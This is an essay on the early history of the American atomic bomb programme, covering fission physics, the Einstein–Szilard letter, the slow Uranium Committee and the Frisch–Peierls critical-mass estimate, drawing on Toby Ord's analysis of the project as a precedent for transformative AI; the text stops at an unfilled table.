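# From the Einstein–Szilard letter to Trinity: the pace of the Manhattan Project

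## Nuclear fission, the two kinds of bomb and the main dates

The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort by the United States, with British and Canadian help, to build the first atomic bombs. It grew out of a discovery by two chemists in Berlin in December 1938 and led to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Strictly, the name refers only to the Army-run part of the work, from the second half of 1942, but American research on the bomb had begun in 1939, in university laboratories and under civilian committees. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) therefore uses "Manhattan Project" only for the last three years and calls the whole effort the "US programme". The distinction is useful because the pace of work differed greatly between the early and late years.

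Ord wrote partly with artificial intelligence in mind. The bomb is one of the few precedents for transformative AI, meaning AI capable of changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The bomb's builders knew from the start how much it would matter, historians have documented it closely, and all five major powers in the war attempted it, which Ord likens to a natural experiment. He also gave reasons for caution, including that AI is not a weapon and that companies may do much of the building. Other writers use single scenes from the history. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, opens with a physicist crossing a London street in 1933.

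### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. All atoms of an element have the same number of protons (92 for uranium), but they can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons; the number in the name is the total of protons and neutrons. Uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons, makes up about 0.7 percent, or one atom in 140 (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short official history).

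Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus by a neutron. A uranium nucleus breaks into two pieces of roughly equal size, which fly apart with great energy, and releases a few neutrons. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, they would release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

In a chain reaction, the neutrons from each fission cause further fissions. If every fission causes two more, the number doubles at each step, and seventy steps turn one fission into more than a billion trillion. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the American government's 1945 public account of the project, described the process in terms of probabilities in a chapter reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive as *Statement Of The Problem*. A neutron may escape from the uranium, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. The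 reaction keeps going only if the fissions release enough neutrons to replace those lost in the other three ways.

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction in given conditions. The threshold exists because neutrons escape through the surface of a lump while fissions happen throughout its volume, and volume grows faster than surface area as the lump gets bigger. In the summer of 1940, American scientists usually guessed that the critical mass of uranium-235 was between one and 100 kilograms. Each kilogram had to be extracted from at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, so they could not tell from that range whether a bomb was practicable.

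Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. At certain intermediate speeds, neutrons tend to be absorbed by uranium-238. A moderator is a substance made of light atoms that slows neutrons by collision without absorbing many of them. The two main ones were graphite and heavy water, which is water containing a heavier isotope of hydrogen. Lumps of natural uranium set in a moderator form a reactor (physicists at the time said "pile"), where a chain reaction can run steadily and under control.

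A bomb cannot work on slow neutrons, because the metal would heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had split. It needs a reaction on fast neutrons in a concentrated material. The sources disagree about when the Americans understood this. According to Ord, nobody in the US programme considered a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained it. But according to Smyth's chapter, Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, mentioned a fast-neutron explosion to Navy representatives in March 1939, and Gosling treats the requirement as common knowledge by 1940. Fermi probably raised a possibility that no American then worked out for separated uranium-235. Smyth noted that the bomb hardly appears in the records between the summer of 1940 and the autumn of 1941, partly because of secrecy and partly because the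 physicists had made a slow-neutron reaction their first objective.

### Two routes to a bomb

In nature, uranium-235 is always mixed with uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them, and their weights differ by little more than one percent. In 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element on a large scale except hydrogen, where one isotope weighs twice as much as the other. Several physical methods could in principle separate uranium's isotopes, but all were slow and very laborious, and the work eventually took more than half of the Manhattan Project's money. The uranium bomb itself was comparatively simple. It was a gun-type weapon, which drives one piece of uranium into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. The Americans used it on Hiroshima without having tested it.

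Plutonium has to come from a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and decays into neptunium (element 93), which then decays into plutonium (element 94). Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium early in 1941 and by May had found that slow neutrons were 1.7 times as likely to split it as to split uranium-235, according to the American Institute of Physics timeline *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

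With plutonium, the difficulty was designing the weapon. Plutonium from a reactor contains a small amount of an unwanted isotope that makes the chain reaction likely to start too soon, while a gun is still bringing the pieces together, and the bomb would then fizzle. In July 1944 the designers abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides at once. Implosion was so much harder, and so uncertain, that officials insisted on the Trinity test in New Mexico, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

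The Americans funded both routes because they could not tell in advance which would succeed. A plutonium device exploded at Trinity three weeks before the uranium bomb was dropped on Hiroshima, so the plutonium route, which had the harder design, was if anything slightly ahead. Ord writes that the Americans finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other, but three days is the interval between the two bombings.

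### Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission

The idea of a nuclear chain reaction came before the discovery of fission. In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* describes him working out a rebuttal as he walked. At a traffic light on Southampton Row, he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. In a recollection that appears in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, he said he "didn't see at the moment just how one would go about finding" such an element.

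The story that Szilard had the idea at a street corner rests on his memory alone, and the BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told it twice with slightly different details. The British patent he applied for in 1934 is firmer evidence. It describes a chain of neutrons, but the reactions he proposed, in beryllium and carbon, relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist, and they would not have worked. Szilard still asked the Patent Office to keep it secret. An official in 1935 could reasonably have ignored the patent, but it was valuable to Szilard, who had already spent five years thinking about the consequences of a chain reaction when uranium proved to be the element he needed.

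The first evidence of nuclear fission came from Berlin, where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons, hoping to make heavier elements. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, they established on 17 December 1938 that one product was barium, whose nucleus is about half the size of uranium's. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany that July. She read the letter in the Swedish town of Kungälv, where she was spending Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist and refugee.

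*An Act of Creation* (Stuewer, 2013) reconstructs the conversation Meitner and Frisch had on a walk in the snow, probably on 24 December. Meitner refused to believe that Hahn had made a chemical mistake. She and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension and pushed apart by electric charge. In an atom as heavy as uranium, the two forces nearly cancel, so a slight disturbance could stretch the drop until it divided. Meitner calculated the energy released from the difference in mass between uranium and its fragments, while Frisch calculated it from the electrical repulsion between the two halves. Both got about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts from a molecule of ordinary fuel or explosive, and the agreement between their results convinced them. Frisch borrowed the word "fission" from the biology of dividing cells, and they published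 their explanation in February 1939 in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939).

Credit for the discovery of fission is still disputed. Hahn won a Nobel Prize for it, but Scientific American's *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1998) traces the discovery to four years of joint work by Meitner, Hahn and Strassmann. Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new elements.

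Frisch told Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, about fission on 3 January 1939. Bohr sailed for New York four days later, and on 26 January he and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington. Ord estimates that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish, but the French group published anyway. By the spring of 1939 any competent physicist who read the journals could have known that a uranium bomb was conceivable, but nobody knew whether one could be built in time for a war.

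### Six and a half years

Ord counts 6.5 years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb: about half a year without serious involvement by the American government, three years of minor support and three years of major support. Minor support began in October 1939, when President Franklin Roosevelt received a warning letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein. Major support began in September 1942, when the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge and the project obtained a very high priority for scarce supplies.

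The boundaries are a little imprecise. January to October 1939 is nine months, not six, and the period of major support could also start in January 1942, when Roosevelt approved production of the bomb. But spending supports Ord's main point, since the US programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the previous three.

In the months before October 1939, Fermi, Szilard and Szilard's fellow Hungarian émigrés Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller took the initiative. Roosevelt then set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. From June 1940 the committee answered to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new organisation for wartime research. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was Bush's closest associate. Britain set up its own body, the MAUD Committee, in response to a memorandum by Frisch and his fellow refugee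 Rudolf Peierls. Early in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton gathered the American work on reactors into the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

Groves built facilities at three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee for separating uranium, Hanford in Washington State for making plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, supervised the project for the President, and in 1945 he chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use and later control. Meanwhile, physicists in Germany worked on fission in their own uranium project, which they called the Uranverein. The Alsos mission, a set of American teams, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got.

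Most of the dates in the table come from Gosling's chronology, and the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* agrees with it where they overlap. The sources differ on the MAUD report, which Gosling dates to 2 July 1941 and AIP to 29 July. Gosling also says Bush and Conant received it on 14 July, so they presumably first read an earlier version than the one AIP dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
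| 17 December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann identify barium in uranium bombarded with neutrons |
| 26 January 1939 | Bohr and Fermi announce fission in Washington |
| March 1939 | Groups in Paris and New York find that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction |
| 29 April 1939 | German scientists and officials hold a secret meeting on fission |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
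| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| 11–12 October 1939 | Roosevelt hears of the letter and decides to set up the Uranium Committee |
| February–March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum in Birmingham |
| April 1940 | Britain forms the future MAUD Committee |
| June 1940 | Bush's National Defense Research Committee takes over the Uranium Committee |
| 24 February 1941 | Seaborg's group identifies plutonium |
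| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a uranium bomb is feasible |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush briefs Roosevelt on the prospects for a bomb |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt gives the Army the task of building the plants |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes charge |
| 25 November 1942 | Groves chooses Los Alamos for the bomb laboratory |
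| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun |
| 27 September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor begins operating |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman becomes President |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 31 May–1 June 1945 | The Interim Committee discusses the use of the bomb |
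| June 1945 | Chicago scientists issue the Franck Report, which proposes a demonstration before any use in war |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test succeeds |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops the uranium bomb on Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States drops the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

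## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the committee that followed

Einstein's letter was the third attempt by physicists in New York to interest the American government in uranium. In March 1939 George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, arranged for Fermi to speak to Navy officers, who asked him to keep them informed. In July Szilard asked Ross Gunn, an adviser to the Navy, for research money, and Gunn explained that the Navy had almost no way to fund such work. Szilard told both stories in *America 1938 through November 1940*, recollections he recorded in 1960. They are the fullest account of how the letter came about, though he was recalling events from two decades earlier.

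Szilard was in a hurry that July because simple calculations had just suggested that uranium in graphite would work much better than uranium in water, which he and Fermi had studied that spring and which absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard sent Fermi four letters in nine days, urging him to skip the detailed measurements and gather enough uranium and graphite to build a reacting system. Fermi, who was away for the summer, answered coolly with a calculation for a uniform mixture of uranium and carbon. Szilard knew Fermi was aware that this arrangement was less favourable, and concluded that he was not taking the matter seriously. Pegram thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn. Szilard gave these two responses as his reasons for going to the government on his own.

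Szilard and Wigner at first wanted only to stop Belgium from selling Germany uranium from the Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove to his summer cabin on Long Island. He had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he quickly saw the implications. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he dictated a draft letter addressed to the Belgian ambassador. Szilard then consulted Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for the New Deal and knew Roosevelt. Sachs told him to bypass the government departments and promised to take a letter to the President personally.

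Szilard went back to Long Island, this time with Teller driving. Afterwards he wrote a short and a long version of the letter, because nobody knew how much the President would read, and Einstein signed the long one. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* describes Einstein as drafting it with Szilard's help, but Szilard's account suggests that Szilard mostly drafted it himself, with Einstein's help.

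### What the letter claimed and requested

Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, told Roosevelt that recent work by Fermi and Szilard seemed to call for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He wrote that it was "almost certain" that physicists could soon release energy through a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprinted, he called bombs "conceivable", "though much less certain". A bomb carried by boat and exploded in a port might destroy the whole port and some of the land around it, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. The great weight makes sense because Szilard was thinking about tons of natural uranium. The letter does not mention separated uranium-235, and nobody had yet identified plutonium.

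Einstein had little evidence about Germany. He reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, belonged to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work. He suggested that this connection might explain why the sales had stopped. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb, although its War Office had begun a secret fission project that spring.

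Einstein's requests were also modest, and he did not ask the government to build a weapon. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter*, he wanted Roosevelt to appoint someone who would keep the administration in touch with the physicists, attend to the supply of uranium ore, of which the United States had no good source, and help find money for experiments.

### Sachs and Roosevelt

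Szilard passed the letter to Sachs in mid-August. Sachs delivered it on 11 October, ten weeks after its date. Gosling writes that Roosevelt took more than two months to see Sachs "after receiving Einstein's letter", but Sachs brought the letter in person, so the President cannot have had it for most of that time. Sachs wanted to read the material aloud because he believed public figures were too swamped with print to take in another document. Then Germany invaded Poland, and he could not get an appointment. By late September Szilard, Wigner and Teller had agreed to give him two more weeks before looking for another way to reach the White House.

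Accounts of the meeting differ slightly. In the Nuclear Museum's version, Sachs gave his own summary, starting with power and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt remarked that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and called in his aide, General Edwin Watson, with the words "This requires action!" In Gosling's version, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, and Sachs persuaded him only over breakfast the next morning. The two versions may well describe different parts of the same two days, but the decision looks much less immediate in Gosling's.

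Roosevelt wrote to Einstein on 19 October that he had set up a committee. Its members were Briggs, Colonel Keith Adamson of Army Ordnance and Commander Gilbert Hoover of the Navy. It first met two days later, with Sachs, Szilard, Wigner and Teller among the guests.

### The first $6,000

Szilard went to Washington for official approval rather than money, which he thought would help him raise funds from private foundations. On 16 October he had asked Union Carbide to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, and an executive had replied that he was a gambling man himself but could not gamble with the stockholders' money.

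At the committee's meeting Teller mentioned a sum, and Adamson asked how much the physicists needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson told them it was naive to expect a new explosive to matter, because a weapon took two wars to prove itself and troop morale decided wars anyway. Wigner answered politely that, if so, perhaps somebody should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then said they could have their $2,000. This dialogue comes from Szilard's memory, but the official record confirms that the military provided money. In Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth says that Briggs reported a transfer of $6,000 from the Army and Navy on 20 February 1940. SHiPS Education's teaching module *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* credits a presidential emergency fund instead. Smyth's version is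 more reliable because he worked from Briggs's own memorandum.

Five days after the meeting, Szilard sent Briggs a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), which shows what he thought the work would require.

| | Szilard's memorandum, 26 October 1939 | Committee's report, 1 November 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | About 100 metric tons, worth $33,000, or $53,000 for a purer grade | 4 tons |
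| Uranium oxide | 10 to 20 metric tons, with 20 tons worth $100,000; up to 50 tons desirable in the country | 50 tons |

Szilard had proposed two stages, so the committee did not simply cut a request for 100 tons to four. He and Fermi could first use a small amount of graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs slow neutrons, which was still unknown. If the absorption was large, the full experiment was bound to fail and nobody need pay for it. If it was very small, he expected everyone to favour going ahead. If it was in between, they would have to build the full pile and risk failure. He thought even a failure would be useful, because it would show that nobody could get a chain reaction by simple means in the near future, and so remove a threat from experiments in other countries. Meanwhile, he wanted the government to line up suppliers, preferably ones willing to lend the material, to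 avoid losing time.

The committee's four tons of graphite were roughly what the first stage required. At the price Szilard quoted for the purer grade, they would have cost about $2,000, the figure he had given Adamson. Fifty tons of uranium oxide at his price would have cost about $250,000, and $6,000 would have bought little more than one ton. On the graphite, the physicists mainly lost time. They had agreement in October 1939 but no money until February 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Fermi worked on cosmic rays while he waited.

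### Why the committee moved slowly

Some of the caution was reasonable. Early in 1939 Fermi had estimated about a ten percent chance that fission would release neutrons and so permit a chain reaction. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi did so by playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard himself assumed the worst and prepared for it. Experiments soon showed that fission does release neutrons, but doubts remained about carbon and the bomb itself. In March 1940 physicists at Columbia and Minnesota showed that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Gosling explains that this suggested a way to produce power, but not necessarily a bomb. To test whether uranium-235 would sustain a reaction with fast neutrons, physicists needed enriched samples, and a single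 mass spectrometer of the time would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram.

The committee also focused on power. Its first report mentioned both power and a bomb, but only its recommendations on the graphite experiments led anywhere. Szilard's memorandum does not contain the word "bomb", and when Pegram took the subject back to the Navy early in 1940, the attraction was an engine for submarines. This emphasis probably did less harm than it might seem. In 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, pointed out to Szilard that the pile would produce a new element that might also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, so the power project was also one of the two routes to a weapon.

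The way the committee was run is harder to defend. Briggs also directed the National Bureau of Standards, and SHiPS Education describes him as near retirement and without any sense of urgency. After October 1939 the committee did not meet again until 28 April 1940, and then only after some pressure. In February Szilard wrote a paper on the graphite system for the *Physical Review* and told Einstein that he would publish it unless the government acted. Einstein wrote to Sachs, and Sachs wrote to Roosevelt, who replied that the committee should meet. By then the members had also heard that a large part of a Berlin institute was working on uranium. They agreed that the work should be pushed harder but made no definite recommendations, preferring to wait for Columbia's figure on carbon, which arrived within weeks and was better than expected.

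The physicists who felt the most urgency were the ones officials trusted least. After Fermi visited the Navy in March 1939, Gunn telephoned a colleague to ask whether he was a Fascist. Briggs at first meant to leave Fermi and Szilard out of the April meeting for secrecy, although they were doing the experiments. He later appointed a technical subcommittee of the people most involved, then opened its meeting by announcing that it would dissolve at the end of the day. He explained that Congress might investigate if the government spent heavily and uranium failed, and that it would be awkward to have acted on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Szilard said this stopped the work for six months. Wigner wrote to Briggs that he would gladly help with any defence problem except uranium. The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* quotes an FBI document that advised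 against employing Einstein on secret matters because of his "radical background".

Smyth adds that the initiative fell to the émigrés partly because American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing.

### Under the National Defense Research Committee

In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the Uranium Committee into Bush's new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Bush kept Briggs as chairman but replaced the military members with scientists. According to the Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research*, he also barred foreign-born scientists from membership, for security. In practice, foreign-born scientists still took part. Gregory Breit, a member, often consulted Wigner and Teller, and by the summer of 1941 Fermi was chairing a theory subcommittee that included Szilard.

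Money was easier to get after the move, but it still came slowly. On 15 June 1940 a group of advisers had recommended about $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for materials, enough to build a fifth to a quarter of the smallest pile that might sustain a reaction. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 in November, fifteen months after Einstein signed the letter. By then, the physicists had spent about $3,200 of the original $6,000 on graphite and cadmium. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all. The Smyth Report compares this with the several million dollars that the NDRC had approved for a single laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the spring of 1941 Briggs himself asked for an outside review, which the National Academy of Sciences set up under Arthur Compton.

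### Did the letter start the Manhattan Project?

Official and museum histories tend to treat Einstein's letter as important to the project. The National Archives' record of the letter credits it with launching the project, and the Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital. There is some support for this view. The Navy had turned the physicists away twice, but after Sachs saw the President they had an official committee to deal with. The committee paid for the graphite measurement of spring 1940, which might otherwise have waited for the NDRC. Sachs's meeting also meant that the NDRC inherited a uranium programme at its founding, and that Roosevelt already knew the subject when Bush brought it to him in October 1941. The Department of Energy is more cautious, calling Roosevelt's approval the first of many decisions that led to the project.

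Ord is much more critical. He says the letter left the American work stuck for three years in "a badly run, resource-poor committee", whose chairman, Briggs, filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Three years is too long, since other bodies had largely superseded the committee by December 1941, but the hundredfold rise in spending from late 1942 supports him. The $300,000 approved by November 1941 is only about two percent of the $15 million he gives for the first three years, so most of the early money must have come after Briggs's committee had lost control. In late 1941, two years after Einstein's warning, Bush decided to push harder, acting on the British findings, the Academy's reviews, a visit to Britain by two American scientists and the urging of several physicists.

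I think the letter began the government's involvement and probably saved some months on the graphite pile, but the decision to build a bomb needed evidence that nobody had in 1939. Bush's organisation was looking for military uses of science anyway, and I doubt it would have missed uranium for long.

### Einstein's regret

Einstein's best-known statement of regret is that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail to develop one. Silver, in an article for 19FortyFive, traces it to *Newsweek* in 1947. In 1954, the year before he died, Einstein went further and told his friend Linus Pauling, the chemist, that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Einstein and the bomb*. Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) omits the rest of the quotation, in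 which Einstein said "there was some justification" because of the danger that the Germans would make such bombs. He also described the letter to Pauling as recommending "that atom bombs be made", which is more than he had asked of Roosevelt in 1939.

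## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the decision to build

In 1939 the Americans had no credible estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, produced one in March 1940. Their estimate was too low by a factor of more than seventy, but it convinced British officials that they had to investigate. The committee those officials set up produced a better estimate, and its report of July 1941 helped persuade the American government to act.

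### Estimates in tons

Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published the first numerical estimate of the critical mass on 1 May 1939. His figure was 40 metric tons, according to Physics Today's *A reader inquires origin of critical mass*, or 12 tons if a surrounding layer reflected escaping neutrons back into the uranium. The physicist Cameron Reed points out in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality* that Perrin was considering uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes. Ord lists the figures as estimates for uranium-235, which makes Perrin look much more mistaken than he was.

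Peierls took up the problem a few weeks later, in a paper that the Cambridge Philosophical Society received on 14 June 1939. He gave a formula for the critical size of a material in which fast neutrons cause fission, but put no numbers into it because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Estimates stayed uncertain for years. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least seven attempts at the calculation between 1939 and 1945. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg mentioned figures from ten kilograms to several tons, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016).

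The quantity of uranium was only part of the difficulty. Frisch and Peierls (1940) explained in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that no block of ordinary uranium would explode, however large, because the uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water would not help, since a slow-neutron bomb would release only about as much energy as ordinary high explosive. Anyone who followed the published work in 1939 had good reason to think an atomic bomb impossible.

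### Nearly pure uranium-235

Frisch moved to Birmingham in the summer of 1939, where Peierls already taught. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens and kept them out of radar work, but it let them study nuclear physics, which officials thought less sensitive. Both knew Bohr's argument that the fission seen with slow neutrons came from uranium-235. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235, as Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

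Removing the uranium-238 would eliminate the main absorber of neutrons. A chain reaction could then run on fast neutrons, quickly enough to release a large part of its energy before the metal flew apart. Frisch and Peierls wrote that this possibility "seems to have been overlooked".

To use Peierls's formula, Frisch and Peierls had to know how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and measure it in barns. Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to measure its cross-section, so they argued on theoretical grounds that almost every collision would cause fission, and assumed a value of 10 barns.

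Their formula then gave a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres, and at their assumed density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs about 600 grams. They thought a kilogram would be a suitable size for a bomb. Five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

Frisch and Peierls also proposed separating the uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope in a gas gathers near a hot surface and the heavier one near a cold surface. They estimated that about 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days.

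### Why the figure was so low

The true critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, according to Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Frisch and Peierls's main mistake was to overestimate the cross-section, for which the best modern value is 1.2 barns. This made their critical radius too small, and because a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its radius, the error in the mass was larger still.

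Physicists still disagree about how excusable the mistake was. In *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, Pearson (2024) argues that 10 barns was "not unreasonable at the time". In *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Reed (2022) reexamined the data relevant to the choice and also found that later printings of the memorandum reproduced copying errors. Mark Chadwick suspects that a measurement from Paris misled Frisch and Peierls. It gave 10 to 11 barns, but for all collisions between fast neutrons and natural uranium, including those that did not cause fission.

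*Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (*European Physical Journal H*, 2026) gives a harsher assessment, identifying two physically wrong assumptions. Frisch and Peierls ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it, although physicists already knew that uranium scattered neutrons strongly. They also assumed a fission cross-section about twenty times the known value. According to the paper, these assumptions and Peierls's approximate formula together lead directly to the radius of 2.1 centimetres.

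The "known" value came from Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who had measured fission by fast neutrons in natural uranium. Bohr and John Wheeler had included his result in a 1939 paper that Frisch and Peierls had read. The result implied a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, which was too low by a factor of three. Pearson has a point, since nobody had measured the separated isotope. But James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, soon realised from Tuve's result that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected, correctly, that Tuve's value was too low.

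The error sped up the work because it made building a bomb look manageable. The American guess of one to 100 kilograms included the right answer but left the scientists undecided. Frisch and Peierls offered a single figure at the bottom of that range. At 100 grams a day, the plant they imagined would have needed more than fifteen months to make 46 kilograms. They might still have written to the government, but they could hardly have promised a bomb after a few months of isotope separation. They admitted that the critical size was the one uncertainty in their conclusions and that a much larger value would make construction harder, so they asked for immediate steps to separate a small sample and settle the question.

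### The case for a counter-threat

The non-technical part of the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) described what the bomb would mean in war. Frisch and Peierls said they did not feel competent to judge its strategic value, but they concluded that it would be "practically irresistible". They wrote that the explosion would probably destroy the centre of a large city, that the wind could carry lethal radioactivity for miles, and that no shelter would protect people on a large scale.

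Frisch and Peierls thought that if Germany had the bomb, the best reply would be to threaten it with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so Britain could not wait for proof that a German bomb existed. They recommended starting production as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with the weapon. Reed sees this reasoning as an early version of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side's power to destroy the other would deter both.

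Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had also thought of a uranium-235 bomb. But the relevant theory was public, so they reasoned that German scientists could be working on one, and a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They suggested watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. They also wanted strict secrecy, because a rumour could give a German scientist the idea.

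Under this argument, a lack of evidence about Germany was no reason to slow down. The argument also depended on the low estimate of the critical mass more than Frisch and Peierls could have known. A plant producing enough material for a real bomb would have been much larger and harder to hide, so British intelligence would have had a better chance of finding one, or of concluding that none existed.

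Frisch and Peierls thought Britain might be unable to use the bomb, because the wind would spread the radioactivity and probably kill many civilians. They considered exploding it underwater near a naval base, but expected flooding and radiation to kill many civilians there too. They argued for possessing the bomb as a deterrent.

### From 600 grams to 25 pounds

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of their department. He sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard asked George Thomson of Imperial College London to assemble a group of physicists. The group became the MAUD Committee, whose name came from a misunderstood reference to a woman called Maud Ray in a telegram from Bohr. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not be members, so Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

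James Chadwick, a member of the committee, spotted the problem with the cross-section and began measuring it with Frisch at the Liverpool cyclotron. Peierls worked on the theory in Birmingham. At Oxford, Franz Simon, another refugee, designed a plant for gaseous diffusion, a method that forces a uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. By the time the committee had a more realistic estimate of how much material was needed, it also had a method of producing it.

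The MAUD Committee finished its *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* in July 1941. The committee wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a uranium bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. The estimates below come from the report, and most of the outcomes come from Ord.

| | Committee's estimate, July 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
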